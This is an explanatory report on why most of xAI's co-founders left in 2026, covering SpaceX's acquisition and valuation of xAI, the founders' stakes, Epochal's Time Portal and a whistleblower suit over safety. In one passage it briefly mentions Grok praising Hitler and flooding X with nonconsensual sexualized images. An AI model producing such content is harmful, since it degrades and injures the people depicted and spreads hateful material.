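| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining, coding | Reported 25 March 2026 | None |
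| Ross Nordeen | Operations for Musk | 27 March 2026 | None |

Most accounts date Kosic's exit to mid-2024, because that is when the news came out. Mathews (2024) broke the story on 28 June in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, but noted that Kosic's LinkedIn profile dated his departure to April. About a month after he left, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. The slides it had shown investors featured Kosic as a founding member who worked on automation, scalability and distributed computing. OpenAI confirmed that it had rehired him, and neither he nor xAI commented.

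*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) gives the months in which Szegedy and Babuschkin left. Yang announced his exit on X and said he would remain an informal adviser while he recovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

Nolan dated Wu's departure to Monday 9 February, while The Information put the announcement early on Tuesday. Wu probably posted when it was still Monday in California but already Tuesday in New York. Ba followed late on Tuesday. In his farewell he wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a pun on the gradient that guides a model's training. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) also quoted his prediction that AI systems able to improve themselves would "likely go live" within a year. He evidently still expected the field to become more important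 soon, but that doesn't explain why he left one of its best-equipped companies.

Pohlen's departure date is well established. Sen (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*, reported that he posted late on Thursday 26 February, and Business Today (2026) quoted him as writing that it was his last day.

Of the earlier departures, Dai's has the least certain date. On 13 March the Financial Times reported that he had left earlier that week, according to The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Business Insider, agreed. But Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026), also published on 13 March, cited The Information for an exit in the week of 2 March. Dai may have stopped working a few days before most of his colleagues heard about it.

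### From reorganization to rebuilding

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. On 11 February, the day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff at a meeting he was dividing the company into four teams. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed them as the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the video generator Imagine, and Macrohard, the project to build AI agents that do the work of a software company. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," Musk said at the meeting, which he then made public on X.

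Co-founders ran three of the four teams. Kroiss led coding, Zhang led Imagine and Pohlen led Macrohard. Pohlen left 15 days after the meeting, Zhang left after 29 days, and reports of Kroiss's exit appeared after 42 days.

Meanwhile, Musk had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to review the staff's work. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Sun Daily, these "fixers" audited xAI and dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate. Il Sole 24 Ore and Futurism's *Back to One* relied on the same report for their accounts of the review, and Futurism called the layoffs "sweeping". Business Insider reported independently that xAI had cut dozens of people from the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February, and that engineers from Tesla and SpaceX were helping to run the company. The two accounts are compatible, since Business Insider's covers a longer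 period. It is unclear how the reviewers judged the work, which matters because people who build cars and rockets may not be good judges of language model research.

xAI reportedly paused Macrohard at about the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 16 March that the pause had come "in the past days" and blamed the loss of talent, above all Pohlen's exit a few weeks after he took over. But Pohlen had been gone for more than two weeks by then. Several other Macrohard leaders had also left, xAI was laying off part of the team, and insiders told Business Insider that Musk was frustrated with its progress. Pohlen's exit probably contributed to the pause, but Musk's cuts may have mattered as much. By early April Macrohard had become a joint project with Tesla.

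On Thursday 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg Government and Futurism gave that date for the post. Electrek (2026) and The Next Web gave Friday 13 March, perhaps because of a time difference or because they wrote about it that day. 12 March is the better date because Bloomberg Government named the weekday and published within a day.

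Electrek pointed out that Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI only six weeks earlier. Musk's admission is more believable because he had just persuaded investors in two of his companies to fund xAI, which gave him a strong reason to keep quiet about its faults. But the admission was also convenient for him, because much of the blame for a badly built company would fall on the people who built it, and nine of the eleven co-founders were no longer there to respond.

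### Did the company outgrow its founders?

Musk's explanation is that the company had changed and some of its people no longer suited it. At the February meeting, he said some employees are better at the early stages of a venture than at the later ones. He also posted that he had reorganized xAI "to improve speed of execution", which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, noted that he didn't specify whether those people had left voluntarily. According to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026), Musk's position was that the exits were necessary and not a sign of dissatisfaction.

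A reasonable argument supports this. A dozen researchers can settle most questions by talking to one another, and each can work on whatever interests him. A company with hundreds of engineers needs managers who set deadlines, divide up computing time and close down projects, and some excellent researchers dislike that work or do it badly. xAI had about 100 employees in mid-2024, according to an estimate from the data company PitchBook that Mathews cited. By March 2026, one group chat included hundreds of its engineers.

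In his post, Musk also pointed to Tesla. According to Business Insider, he pushed out Martin Eberhard, a Tesla co-founder and its former chief executive, in 2008, and another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, left soon after. Tesla later became the world's most valuable carmaker. But it had few competitors in electric cars at the time of those departures, whereas xAI was already behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

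The departures of Wu and Ba fit Musk's account best. Business Insider reported that xAI had narrowed both men's roles before they left, and they resigned a day or two before Musk announced the new structure. They may have seen the plan and disliked their place in it.

The explanation doesn't fit several of the other departures well. Kosic left nine months after xAI's public launch, when the company was still at an early stage. Yang gave a medical reason, three weeks before the reorganization. Pohlen, Zhang and Kroiss were all running teams in the structure Musk had designed for the company's next phase, which is odd if he believed they were unsuited to it. He may have changed his mind when their teams disappointed him, but in that case they left because of poor results, not the company's age.

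### Weak products and lost duties

The Financial Times reported that kind of disappointment with xAI's coding tools, which were losing to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Two people familiar with the decision told the newspaper that Musk had blamed Zhang for the problems and taken away his main duties. Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving. Dai, who worked on the coding model, left that week or the week before.

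Musk's complaints had started earlier and covered more than coding. Theo Wayt of The Information reported in early February that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress. Wu and Ba resigned the following week, and Wayt then predicted that more senior people would go. Five more co-founders left by the end of March. The Next Web reported that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance, and Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* gave a similar account based on the Financial Times. The best evidence for the theory is that leaders left soon after Musk complained about their products, since ordinary turnover wouldn't normally follow a boss's complaints so closely.

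Musk was still saying much the same in August, when SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a report in The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, about Musk's first meeting with Cursor's whole staff. He reportedly told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries while xAI had "fallen behind". By then nobody was asking him to justify the spring departures, so he probably meant what he had said about the products in March.

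It is much less certain that Musk removed the founders because of it. Only Zhang is specifically reported to have lost duties and then left. The Sun Daily's headline says Musk ousted "founders", but the article says only that Dai "left". Business Insider wrote that Musk appeared to suggest in a post on X that he had fired the co-founders, but it didn't quote the post or say which co-founders he meant. Musk also had a reason to present the departures as firings, because a chief executive looks more in control if he dismisses his founders than if they quit.

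Pohlen could belong in either group. Musk was frustrated with Macrohard, but he answered Pohlen's farewell post with appreciation, and Pohlen had thanked him for "taking me on board". Both messages are weak evidence, because people who have just left a company, and whose wealth depends on its shares, rarely criticize it in public. Curry observed that none of the first six to leave had shown any hostility, but that is weak evidence for the same reason.

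### Long hours and a demanding boss

Critics blamed Musk for the exits. Wayt wrote that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. The Next Web argued more broadly that Musk's appetite for risk and fast iteration had produced extraordinary results in hardware at SpaceX and Tesla, but worked less well in research, where the most valuable people can easily find other jobs and won't put up with much instability. It cited as precedents the steady loss of senior staff at Tesla and Twitter's loss of about 80% of its workforce within months of Musk's purchase.

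An engineer who tests a rocket valve often learns within days whether it works, but a new training method may take months to pay off, and many never do. A manager who demands visible progress every week could therefore get mostly small, safe improvements, and the researchers with the most ambitious ideas would have the most reason to leave. However, none of the eleven has publicly described xAI this way.

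Two of them did mention how hard they had worked. Yang wrote that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but that the symptoms weren't noticeable until he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system. Pohlen told his former team that "no one burns the midnight oil better" and listed sleeping more than eight hours as his first priority. Yang was offering his own theory of his illness, and Pohlen was partly joking, but both were describing their own experience. Their accounts agree with the Financial Times, which reported that researchers kept leaving because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands. In March The Next Web also reported poor morale and said insiders blamed the exits on both burnout and Musk's management style.

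Musk's management style was not new, so it can't by itself explain why the co-founders began leaving so much faster in 2026. An engineer who worked at Tesla around the time of its 2010 stock market launch told Business Insider that Musk came by people's desks every week and asked them to explain their work, and that those who failed to convince him lost their jobs. The xAI co-founders presumably knew his reputation when they joined. About one left every ten months from the company's launch until the end of 2025, compared with about one every eight days from 20 January to 27 March 2026.

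Wayt's version can explain the timing, because it says the trouble starts when Musk turns his attention to a problem, and in early 2026 he turned it to Grok. Exhaustion also builds up, so several people who started together might reach their limit within a few months of one another. But the critics' theory then depends on the weak products, because it describes how Musk reacted to them, so it is no longer a rival explanation.

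The Next Web went beyond its evidence when it wrote that all eleven had "chosen to leave" and that xAI's problems were therefore organizational. According to the Financial Times, Zhang had little choice. Yang was ill, and Kosic had gone to OpenAI almost two years earlier.

Grok's public scandals are another possible source of discontent. Nolan noted that the chatbot praised Hitler in the summer of 2025 and flooded X late that year with sexualized images of people who hadn't consented. Ba was responsible for safety as well as research, so he might well have had views about both episodes, but he gave no hint of them in his farewell post. No other co-founder cited the scandals as a reason for leaving.

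### Better offers and valuable shares

The exits may also have partly reflected normal turnover in the field. Nolan noted that AI researchers often move to rival laboratories or start their own companies, though she considered the scale at xAI unusual. The Next Web reported that Meta had offered some researchers as much as $300 million over four years. The Financial Times cited burnout and better offers from rivals as reasons xAI's researchers kept leaving.

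This explains the early exits well. Kosic went back to his previous employer and Babuschkin left to become an investor, both long before any reorganization or audit. It is harder to apply to the February 2026 exits, because neither Wu nor Ba named a new employer and Pohlen said he hadn't decided what to do. Someone with a signed offer might keep it quiet, but silence isn't evidence of one.

The merger could also have given founders a financial reason to leave. It had just turned their stakes into shares of SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, and Curry expected more founders to cash in. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Business Insider that people who leave at such a moment either think the company is overpriced or have no faith in its management. "Either way, it doesn't look good," he said. His explanations leave out illness and dismissal, which together probably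 account for at least two of the eight exits in 2026.

The dates don't suggest that the founders left to sell their shares. SpaceX's shares didn't start trading until June, and resigning in February didn't let anyone sell sooner. Employees who leave normally keep the shares they have already earned but lose those they would have earned by staying, so an approaching stock market launch is usually a reason to stay. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, told Business Insider that companies typically take steps to keep their best people from leaving before a launch. The merger may have contributed indirectly, by making some founders rich enough on paper that they no longer felt they had to tolerate a hard job.

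That effect is hard to separate from the reorganization's by timing alone, because Musk announced the four teams only nine days after the merger. Wu and Ba left about a week after the merger, a day or two before the announcement, and the other five left after both.

Other employees were leaving too. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who left in the weeks around Wu's and Ba's announcements, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of about a dozen senior engineers. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, left at about the same time as he did. During the previous year xAI had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering. Most of these people had no founder's stake to cash in, and many had presumably joined after the start-up's first months. Explanations that apply only to founders therefore can't fully account for the departures, while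 pressure over weak products and long hours would affect everyone.

### Kroiss and Nordeen

The evidence supports different causes for different founders' departures, such as a job at OpenAI for Kosic, illness for Yang and the loss of his duties for Zhang. These causes can't simply be assumed to apply to the last two, Kroiss and Nordeen. Neither gave a public reason at the time, and Nordeen did not announce his departure. AI News' *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026) repeats a Business Insider report that Kroiss told people he was leaving, but any reasons he gave them have not become public.

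The most obvious possible reason for Kroiss's departure is the trouble with xAI's coding tools. Musk put him in charge of coding in February and declared the tools a failure a month later. On the day of the "not built right" post, xAI brought in two senior people from Cursor to work on the problem, and two weeks later Kroiss was leaving.

Reporters disagree about who was responsible for coding. Reuters named Kroiss in February. The Financial Times reported in March that Musk blamed Zhang, and Business Insider later wrote that Zhang had led Grok Code while Kroiss "also worked on the coding initiative". Perhaps Musk moved the job from one to the other, or they shared it. Kroiss may have escaped blame if Zhang took it, and no report says that Musk criticized Kroiss or took any duties away from him.

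The way he left also doesn't show whether he resigned or was dismissed. He seems to have had time to tell people himself, which looks more like a resignation, but Zhang also told colleagues himself after losing his main duties.

Musk's remark about early and later stages does not fit Kroiss's technical skills well. He specialized in making programs run on thousands of chips at once, which a company needs more as its clusters grow. Whether he was equally good at managing a large team is unknown. He may also have wanted to start a company. He founded Epochal with Zhang and Dai, who had left xAI a few weeks before him. The three could have been planning it in March, which would explain why he left, but they could just as easily have begun talking in the summer, when all of them were free. The eight months between his exit and the launch are consistent with both possibilities.

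Nordeen's case is different because he didn't build Grok, so its weaknesses were not obviously his fault. He may have burned out, though his caption about "touching some grass" would fit either exhaustion or making light of being fired. He had worked alongside Musk during the Twitter takeover, so he knew better than most of the other co-founders what the work would be like, and he had put up with it for longer.

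A more specific possibility is that managers arriving from SpaceX and Tesla took over some of Nordeen's coordinating work, so Musk needed him less. The dates fit, since they came a few weeks before Nordeen left, but this is an inference that no reporter has confirmed. A good objection is that Nordeen had himself come from Tesla and was close to Musk's family, which made him just the kind of person Musk was bringing in.

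Asia Business Daily, citing Business Insider, wrote that he had resigned. Business Insider's fuller article a week later left open whether he quit or Musk dismissed him, so Asia Business Daily probably used "resigned" to mean only that he had left.

Nordeen left five days before SpaceX confidentially filed for its stock market launch on 1 April. Franco Granda, an analyst at PitchBook, told Business Insider that the companies were "clearly" trying to get organised before the launch. Musk may have wanted to settle who was running xAI before the filing, and removing Nordeen could have been part of that. But Granda was talking about the whole shake-up, and SpaceX had been preparing the filing for months, so almost any departure that spring would have fallen close to some step in the process.

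## The $250 billion valuation, the founders' shares and their new companies

SpaceX had owned xAI for less than eight weeks when Nordeen left. It bought the company on 2 February 2026, paying with its own shares. The Next Web reported that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and called it the largest merger by valuation in history. Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, so the price didn't come from bargaining between independent parties.

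### Where the price came from

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 3 June before its IPO, says that each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. In an exchange like this, the ratio matters much more than the dollar figures. If Musk had valued xAI at $125 billion and SpaceX at $500 billion, every shareholder would have ended up with the same percentage of the merged company. The deal valued xAI at a quarter as much as SpaceX, so xAI's shareholders would own about a fifth of the merged company. A higher ratio would have increased their stake at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders, and a lower one would have reduced it.

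Musk also had a personal interest in a high valuation. Under a pay award from November 2025, he could earn up to twelve blocks of stock, each worth 1% of xAI, as the company's value passed milestones between $213 billion and $1.3 trillion. To earn them, he also had to stay for ten years, and xAI had to raise at least $2 billion from investors at each milestone. SpaceX canceled the award in March 2026 and gave him a new one tied to its own market value and to building data centers in space.

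The $250 billion valuation had some outside support. Investors in xAI's last funding round, the Series E, paid $75.46 a share, and SpaceX offered eligible xAI staff the same amount in cash for each share they didn't want to exchange. The Next Web put xAI's valuation in the January stage of that round at about $230 billion. The other $20 billion was probably the money raised in the round. xAI had authorized 265 million Series E shares, and selling them all at $75.46 would have raised $20.0 billion. If so, SpaceX paid no premium over the Series E price.

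But that price is a poor guide to the value of the whole company. Series E investors bought preferred stock, which entitled them to get their money back before common shareholders received anything if xAI was sold cheaply or shut down. Common stock lacks that protection and is normally worth less, so multiplying the Series E price by the total number of shares overstates a company's value. The round had also raised only $13.5 billion by the end of 2025, about 5% of $250 billion.

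xAI's results are harder to square with the price. The part of SpaceX that contains xAI and X had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX therefore paid about 78 times revenue for a business that spent almost $3 for every dollar it took in. By the same measure it valued itself at about 65 times revenue, although its rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion. They were also growing faster, with revenue up 36% in 2025 compared with 22% at xAI and X. Buyers do pay high multiples for young companies they expect to grow quickly, but xAI's sales in 2025 gave little sign of that growth.

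Much of the revenue didn't come from AI. The research firm PitchBook forecast in its *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) that X would bring in $1.6 billion in 2026, 11% less than in 2025. That implies about $1.8 billion for X in 2025, more than half of the $3.2 billion, unless PitchBook and SpaceX divide the business differently.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's revenue as scant and said much of it came from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's figures don't show this. Tesla accounted for only about $6 million of the total, but the figures exclude sales between SpaceX, xAI and X, which Bloomberg may have counted.

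Bloomberg was right about the debt. In March, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used it to pay off $18.9 billion that X and xAI owed, including $1.2 billion in penalties for early repayment. SpaceX's shareholders took on those debts in addition to the $250 billion.

Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX carried over xAI's assets at their old book values and added no goodwill, so the $250 billion never appeared on its balance sheet. A company that buys another normally records the assets at their current value and books the rest of the price as goodwill.

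According to Bloomberg Government, SOC Investment Group argued in its June complaint to the regulator that the founders' exits and Musk's talk of rebuilding should have prompted SpaceX to consider an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth what the accounts show. SpaceX had no $250 billion to write down, which weakens this part of the complaint. The argument could still apply to older and much smaller amounts, such as the $11.8 billion of goodwill that the combined group already carried at the end of 2025.

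### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla agreed in January to buy $2 billion of xAI's Series E stock, but the purchase needed regulatory approval, and SpaceX owned xAI by the time the waiting period ended. Tesla therefore received 18,990,195 SpaceX shares instead of xAI shares, counted after the five-for-one stock split in May. That number matches a $2 billion purchase at $75.46 a share, converted at the merger's exchange ratio. SpaceX issued the shares on 12 March, within a day of Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right".

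Tesla shareholders sued Musk over the investment, and the suit was still pending when Kroiss and Nordeen left in late March 2026. The shareholders accused Musk of breaching his fiduciary duty, his legal obligation to put the company's interests ahead of his own, by directing Tesla's money into his private venture. Musk owned about 20% of Tesla, so roughly $1.6 billion of the $2 billion effectively came from other shareholders. The Next Web wrote that his March admission about xAI's products had strengthened the shareholders' case.

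Tesla's stake was worth $2.56 billion at SpaceX's IPO price in June, so the investment has done well on paper. That makes it harder for the shareholders to argue that Tesla lost money, but their main complaint is about a conflict of interest, and a conflicted decision can be improper even if it turns out well.

### What the merger did to a founder's shares

xAI sold its Series A shares at $1.00 each and later series at $11.97, $21.65, $36.56 and finally $75.46, so early stock had gained greatly in value before the merger. Founders usually hold common stock, which had ranked behind investors' preferred stock for payouts. The merger removed that disadvantage by converting both kinds at the same rate, 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share.

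Suppose a founder owned 0.1% of xAI. The stake was about 3.3 million shares, worth $250 million at the deal price. After the merger and the stock split, it became about 2.37 million SpaceX shares, or 0.02% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The founder's percentage fell because the combined company was much bigger than xAI, but the stake's value didn't change on the day of the deal.

The combined company's shares began trading publicly on 12 June. SpaceX sold about 556 million new shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported the 19% rise on the first day, and PitchBook gave the closing price on the second.

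| Date | Price of a SpaceX share | Value of the founder's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, 2 February | $105.32 | $250 million |
| IPO price | $135.00 | $320 million |
| First day's close, 12 June | About $161 | About $381 million |
| Second day's close | $192.50 | $457 million |

The merger price in the table is calculated from $75.46 and the exchange ratio, adjusted for the split. At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, and 0.02% of that would be $354 million. The $320 million figure is more accurate because SpaceX had more shares by then, including those it sold in the IPO and about 1.3 billion restricted shares it had granted to Musk in January and March. The new shares reduced the founder's stake to about 0.018%.

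The rise in SpaceX's share price doesn't show that xAI was worth $250 billion, since investors were also buying rockets and Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. PitchBook forecast that AI infrastructure would bring in $16.3 billion of SpaceX's $37.5 billion revenue in 2026, largely because Anthropic and Google had agreed to rent computing power. This suggests that investors weren't mainly paying for Grok either. A founder who had helped build Grok therefore held shares whose price depended much more on other parts of SpaceX.

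### Vesting, cash and the lock-up

A founder who left early might not have kept the whole stake, because people who leave normally lose any stock that hasn't yet vested, or been earned. The merger left existing vesting terms in place. Under one schedule SpaceX described for restricted stock, a quarter vests after the first year and the rest vests monthly until the end of the fourth. On those terms, someone who left after 13 months would keep 27% of the grant, and someone who left after three years, as Kroiss and Nordeen did, would keep 75%. The founders may have negotiated different terms.

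SpaceX's accounts may show such losses. In 2025 the group canceled restricted stock awards covering 42 million shares, counted as SpaceX stock. The awards were worth almost nothing when granted, which is typical of stock from a company's first months. Companies often cancel awards because the holder has left, and Szegedy and Babuschkin both left xAI that year. But SpaceX didn't identify the holders, and other early employees also left in 2025.

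SpaceX spent $2.4 billion buying out current and former xAI employees as part of the merger, so some staff received cash before the IPO even though the deal was described as "all-stock". Employees didn't have to resign to take the money, but it may have made resigning easier for those who did. In 2025, SpaceX had already paid one unnamed shareholder $600 million for xAI common stock.

Everyone who kept their shares faced a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which existing shareholders agree not to sell. It exists mainly to prevent a flood of shares from pushing down the price. Under the terms in the June filing, Musk had to wait 366 days and some other shareholders agreed to restrictions lasting into 2027. For the rest the lock-up lasted 180 days, until early December 2026, but SpaceX released their shares in stages:

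- 20% after it published its second-quarter results
- 7% on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days
- 28% after its third-quarter results
- the remainder on the 180th day, although 10% could come out much earlier if the share price had risen enough

A founder with 2.37 million shares could have sold about 475,000 of them at the first stage, for $64 million at the IPO price. The founder therefore couldn't yet sell most of a stake reported in June as worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

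None of this shows what any of the eleven owned. SpaceX's ownership table lists its directors, its top executives and anyone holding more than 5% of a class of its stock, and Musk is the only xAI co-founder in it. The others' absence rules out only holdings above that 5% threshold, which for SpaceX's main class of shares was worth about $47 billion at the IPO price. The 0.1% in the example is a round number, and a founder may have owned several times as much or much less.

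### Epochal and the Time Portal

Zhang put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, the forecasting company he launched with Kroiss and Dai on 24 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin. The company has named no other investors. The origin of Zhang's money is not public.

An AI agent can learn to forecast by making many predictions and having software score each one against what happened. Practicing on future events is slow, because the agent may have to wait months to find out whether it was right. Past events have known answers, but those answers are all over the web. An agent asked to predict the 2016 US presidential election and allowed to search the web will quickly find out who won.

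The company's first product, Time Portal, is meant to solve this by showing the agent the web as it was on a chosen date. Epochal says its archive covers 30 years and more than a trillion pages, with versions of busy sites saved down to the minute. The agent works on a simulated Linux computer whose clock, software and downloads match the chosen date, so that it can't tell the date is simulated. The agent can research a question using only the information available at the time, and the software can score its answer immediately.

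To test this, Epochal had agents forecast 347 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events. A few weeks later, it had agents forecast the same questions using Time Portal, set to the original dates. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

This is good evidence that the replay works. If news from after the chosen date had leaked into the archive, agents would have been much more confident about events that had since happened, and the new forecasts would have differed from the old ones. Missing pages would probably have changed the forecasts too.

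But the correlation compares forecasts with other forecasts and never with what happened, so it can't show that either set was accurate. Suppose an agent gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and in the replay gives them 78%, 32% and 11%. The correlation is above 0.99. If the first event then fails to happen and the other two do happen, the agent was badly wrong both times. Accuracy needs a different measure, such as the Brier score:

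$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability for question *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The agent in the example gets about 0.65 for its original forecasts, despite its nearly perfect correlation.

Even as a test of the replay, the 0.98 correlation is incomplete. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so it would be 1 even if every forecast had come out exactly ten points higher in Time Portal. The test also went back only a few weeks. Copies of the web from 1998 are likely to be much patchier than copies from last month, so a good result on recent pages is weak evidence about older ones.

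A harder problem is that a model can already have learned the answer in training. Text from 2025 includes many accounts of the 2016 election, and hiding the later web from a model trained on that text doesn't remove what it learned. Epochal's test largely avoided this by using questions that were still open when the agents first answered them. To train on older events, the company would need models trained only on earlier text, or some way to keep a model from using what it had learned about the outcome.

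The product suits Kroiss's background in reinforcement learning at DeepMind. Time Portal's old news could play the same role as the Atari games in his earlier systems. Epochal hasn't said who does what, so his part in the product is a guess. The company also hasn't said how it collected the archive or whether it has licenses for the pages, which could become a legal problem if publishers object. Developers can try a limited version for free.

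### The other co-founders

Igor Babuschkin left xAI to become an investor, but a year later he was running his own AI company, River AI. It raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, eleven times what Zhang put into Epochal. At least four of the eleven have started AI companies since leaving.

Kyle Kosic, who had gone back to OpenAI in 2024, left it in 2026 to join Project Prometheus. Jeff Bezos started the company in 2025 to apply AI to the physical world, including industry.

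Yang, Pohlen, Wu, Ba and Nordeen all left xAI without announcing a new job. If Nordeen has since taken one, it has attracted far less attention than Epochal or River AI.

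## How Musk refilled the jobs, and what xAI has produced since

Musk started recruiting before Kroiss and Nordeen had left. In March, xAI hired two senior people from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and coding tools were the xAI products Musk was most unhappy with. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the market for AI coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $22.2 billion by 2030.

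Milich and Ginsberg could take on the coding part of Kroiss's job. They were less obvious replacements for him in pretraining, because Cursor had built much of its business on models from other companies, including OpenAI, and designing a coding assistant takes different skills from keeping a training run going on 200,000 chips.

Musk also posted that he and a colleague were going back through old job applications to reconsider people xAI had turned down, some of them without an interview, and added "My apologies." This was an easy way to find engineers who had once wanted to work there. But the best of them had probably found good jobs since, and xAI was unlikely to have rejected anyone qualified to run pretraining. It is unclear how many people xAI hired this way.

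### A president from Starlink

On 10 April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX who worked on Starlink, became xAI's president. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left in the same reshuffle.

Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centers in orbit, which would need people who know how to make, launch and operate large numbers of satellites. That makes Nicolls, a satellite executive, a less surprising choice to run a company that trains language models. Like Nordeen, he had also already worked for Musk.

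xAI hasn't announced who took over pretraining. The likeliest candidate is Aman Madaan, who had been leading work on Grok's main model since February and may simply have absorbed the rest of Kroiss's job. But xAI restructured the Grok team again in May, so the February arrangement may not have lasted.

xAI hasn't announced a successor to Nordeen either, and there may not be one. His role was informal, and a president can do much of the same coordinating work. Nicolls and the other managers from SpaceX and Tesla have probably divided that work among themselves.

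The formal chain of command became simpler once xAI was a division of SpaceX. Nicolls runs the division, and Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, is its chief product officer. Both presumably answer to Musk, though SpaceX hasn't published detailed reporting lines.

The co-founders' exits may have changed how often anyone argued with Musk, though they gave him no new formal power, since he could already overrule all eleven of them. A manager whose whole career has been at Musk's companies has more to lose by telling him a deadline is impossible than a researcher with a founder's stake and an independent reputation. The manager may also know better how to tell him.

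### $60 billion for Cursor

After hiring two people from Cursor, xAI announced a deal on 21 April that let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in 2026 or pay $10 billion for the work the two companies were doing together. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor. It completed the purchase on 14 August.

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued it in November 2025. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion even if it had not bought Cursor, so in June it had to decide whether the whole company was worth another $50 billion. Paying in its own stock made the price easier to bear, since $60 billion was about 3.4% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion IPO valuation.

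The price also shows roughly how badly Musk wanted to fix xAI's coding tools. It was almost a quarter of the $250 billion at which SpaceX had valued all of xAI, including X, six months earlier. Pearl cited an April Bloomberg report that xAI staff often used Anthropic's Claude to write code. They had free access to Grok and good reason to be seen using it, so their use of Claude suggests that Grok was worse for coding that spring.

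The purchase led to a dispute with OpenAI, one of several companies whose models programmers can choose in Cursor. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop providing its models, saying that Musk's companies had violated contracts. One of its complaints concerned distillation, the training of a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In April, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk had testified that xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models in this way to develop Grok, and argued that AI companies generally do this to one another. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December.

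Musk first addressed Cursor's whole staff in mid-August, at the meeting where he reportedly said xAI had "fallen behind". According to The Information's account, summarized by Pearl, he also praised Anthropic and said Grok was not the leader in its market. He told the staff that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. The argument is strange, because a technology nobody can control would be no safer if SpaceX built it. But it did make clear to the new employees that speed was the priority.

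### Who answers for safety

Jimmy Ba reportedly oversaw safety as well as research until he left in February. xAI hasn't announced who took over that responsibility either.

A lawsuit has since raised doubts about how well Ba did that part of the job. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes his allegations. Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety, especially in Grok, virtually guaranteed unlawful acts ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safeguards he proposed and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just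 before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge and wants damages, without naming a sum. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters.

These are one side's claims in a dispute over money. Kim has some standing in the field, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, had named him its president the week before he sued. The appointment makes it less likely that he invented his interest in the subject afterward, but it doesn't show why Ba fired him.

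The lawsuit is unusual in presenting Musk as the one who wanted safety testing. Kim says Musk expected it to be done properly and Ba ignored his instructions. If Kim is right, Ba's departure hurt safety at xAI less than his responsibilities would suggest, and may even have improved it. But Kim has a legal reason to describe events this way, because an employee fired for doing what the chief executive asked has a stronger case than one fired for resisting company policy.

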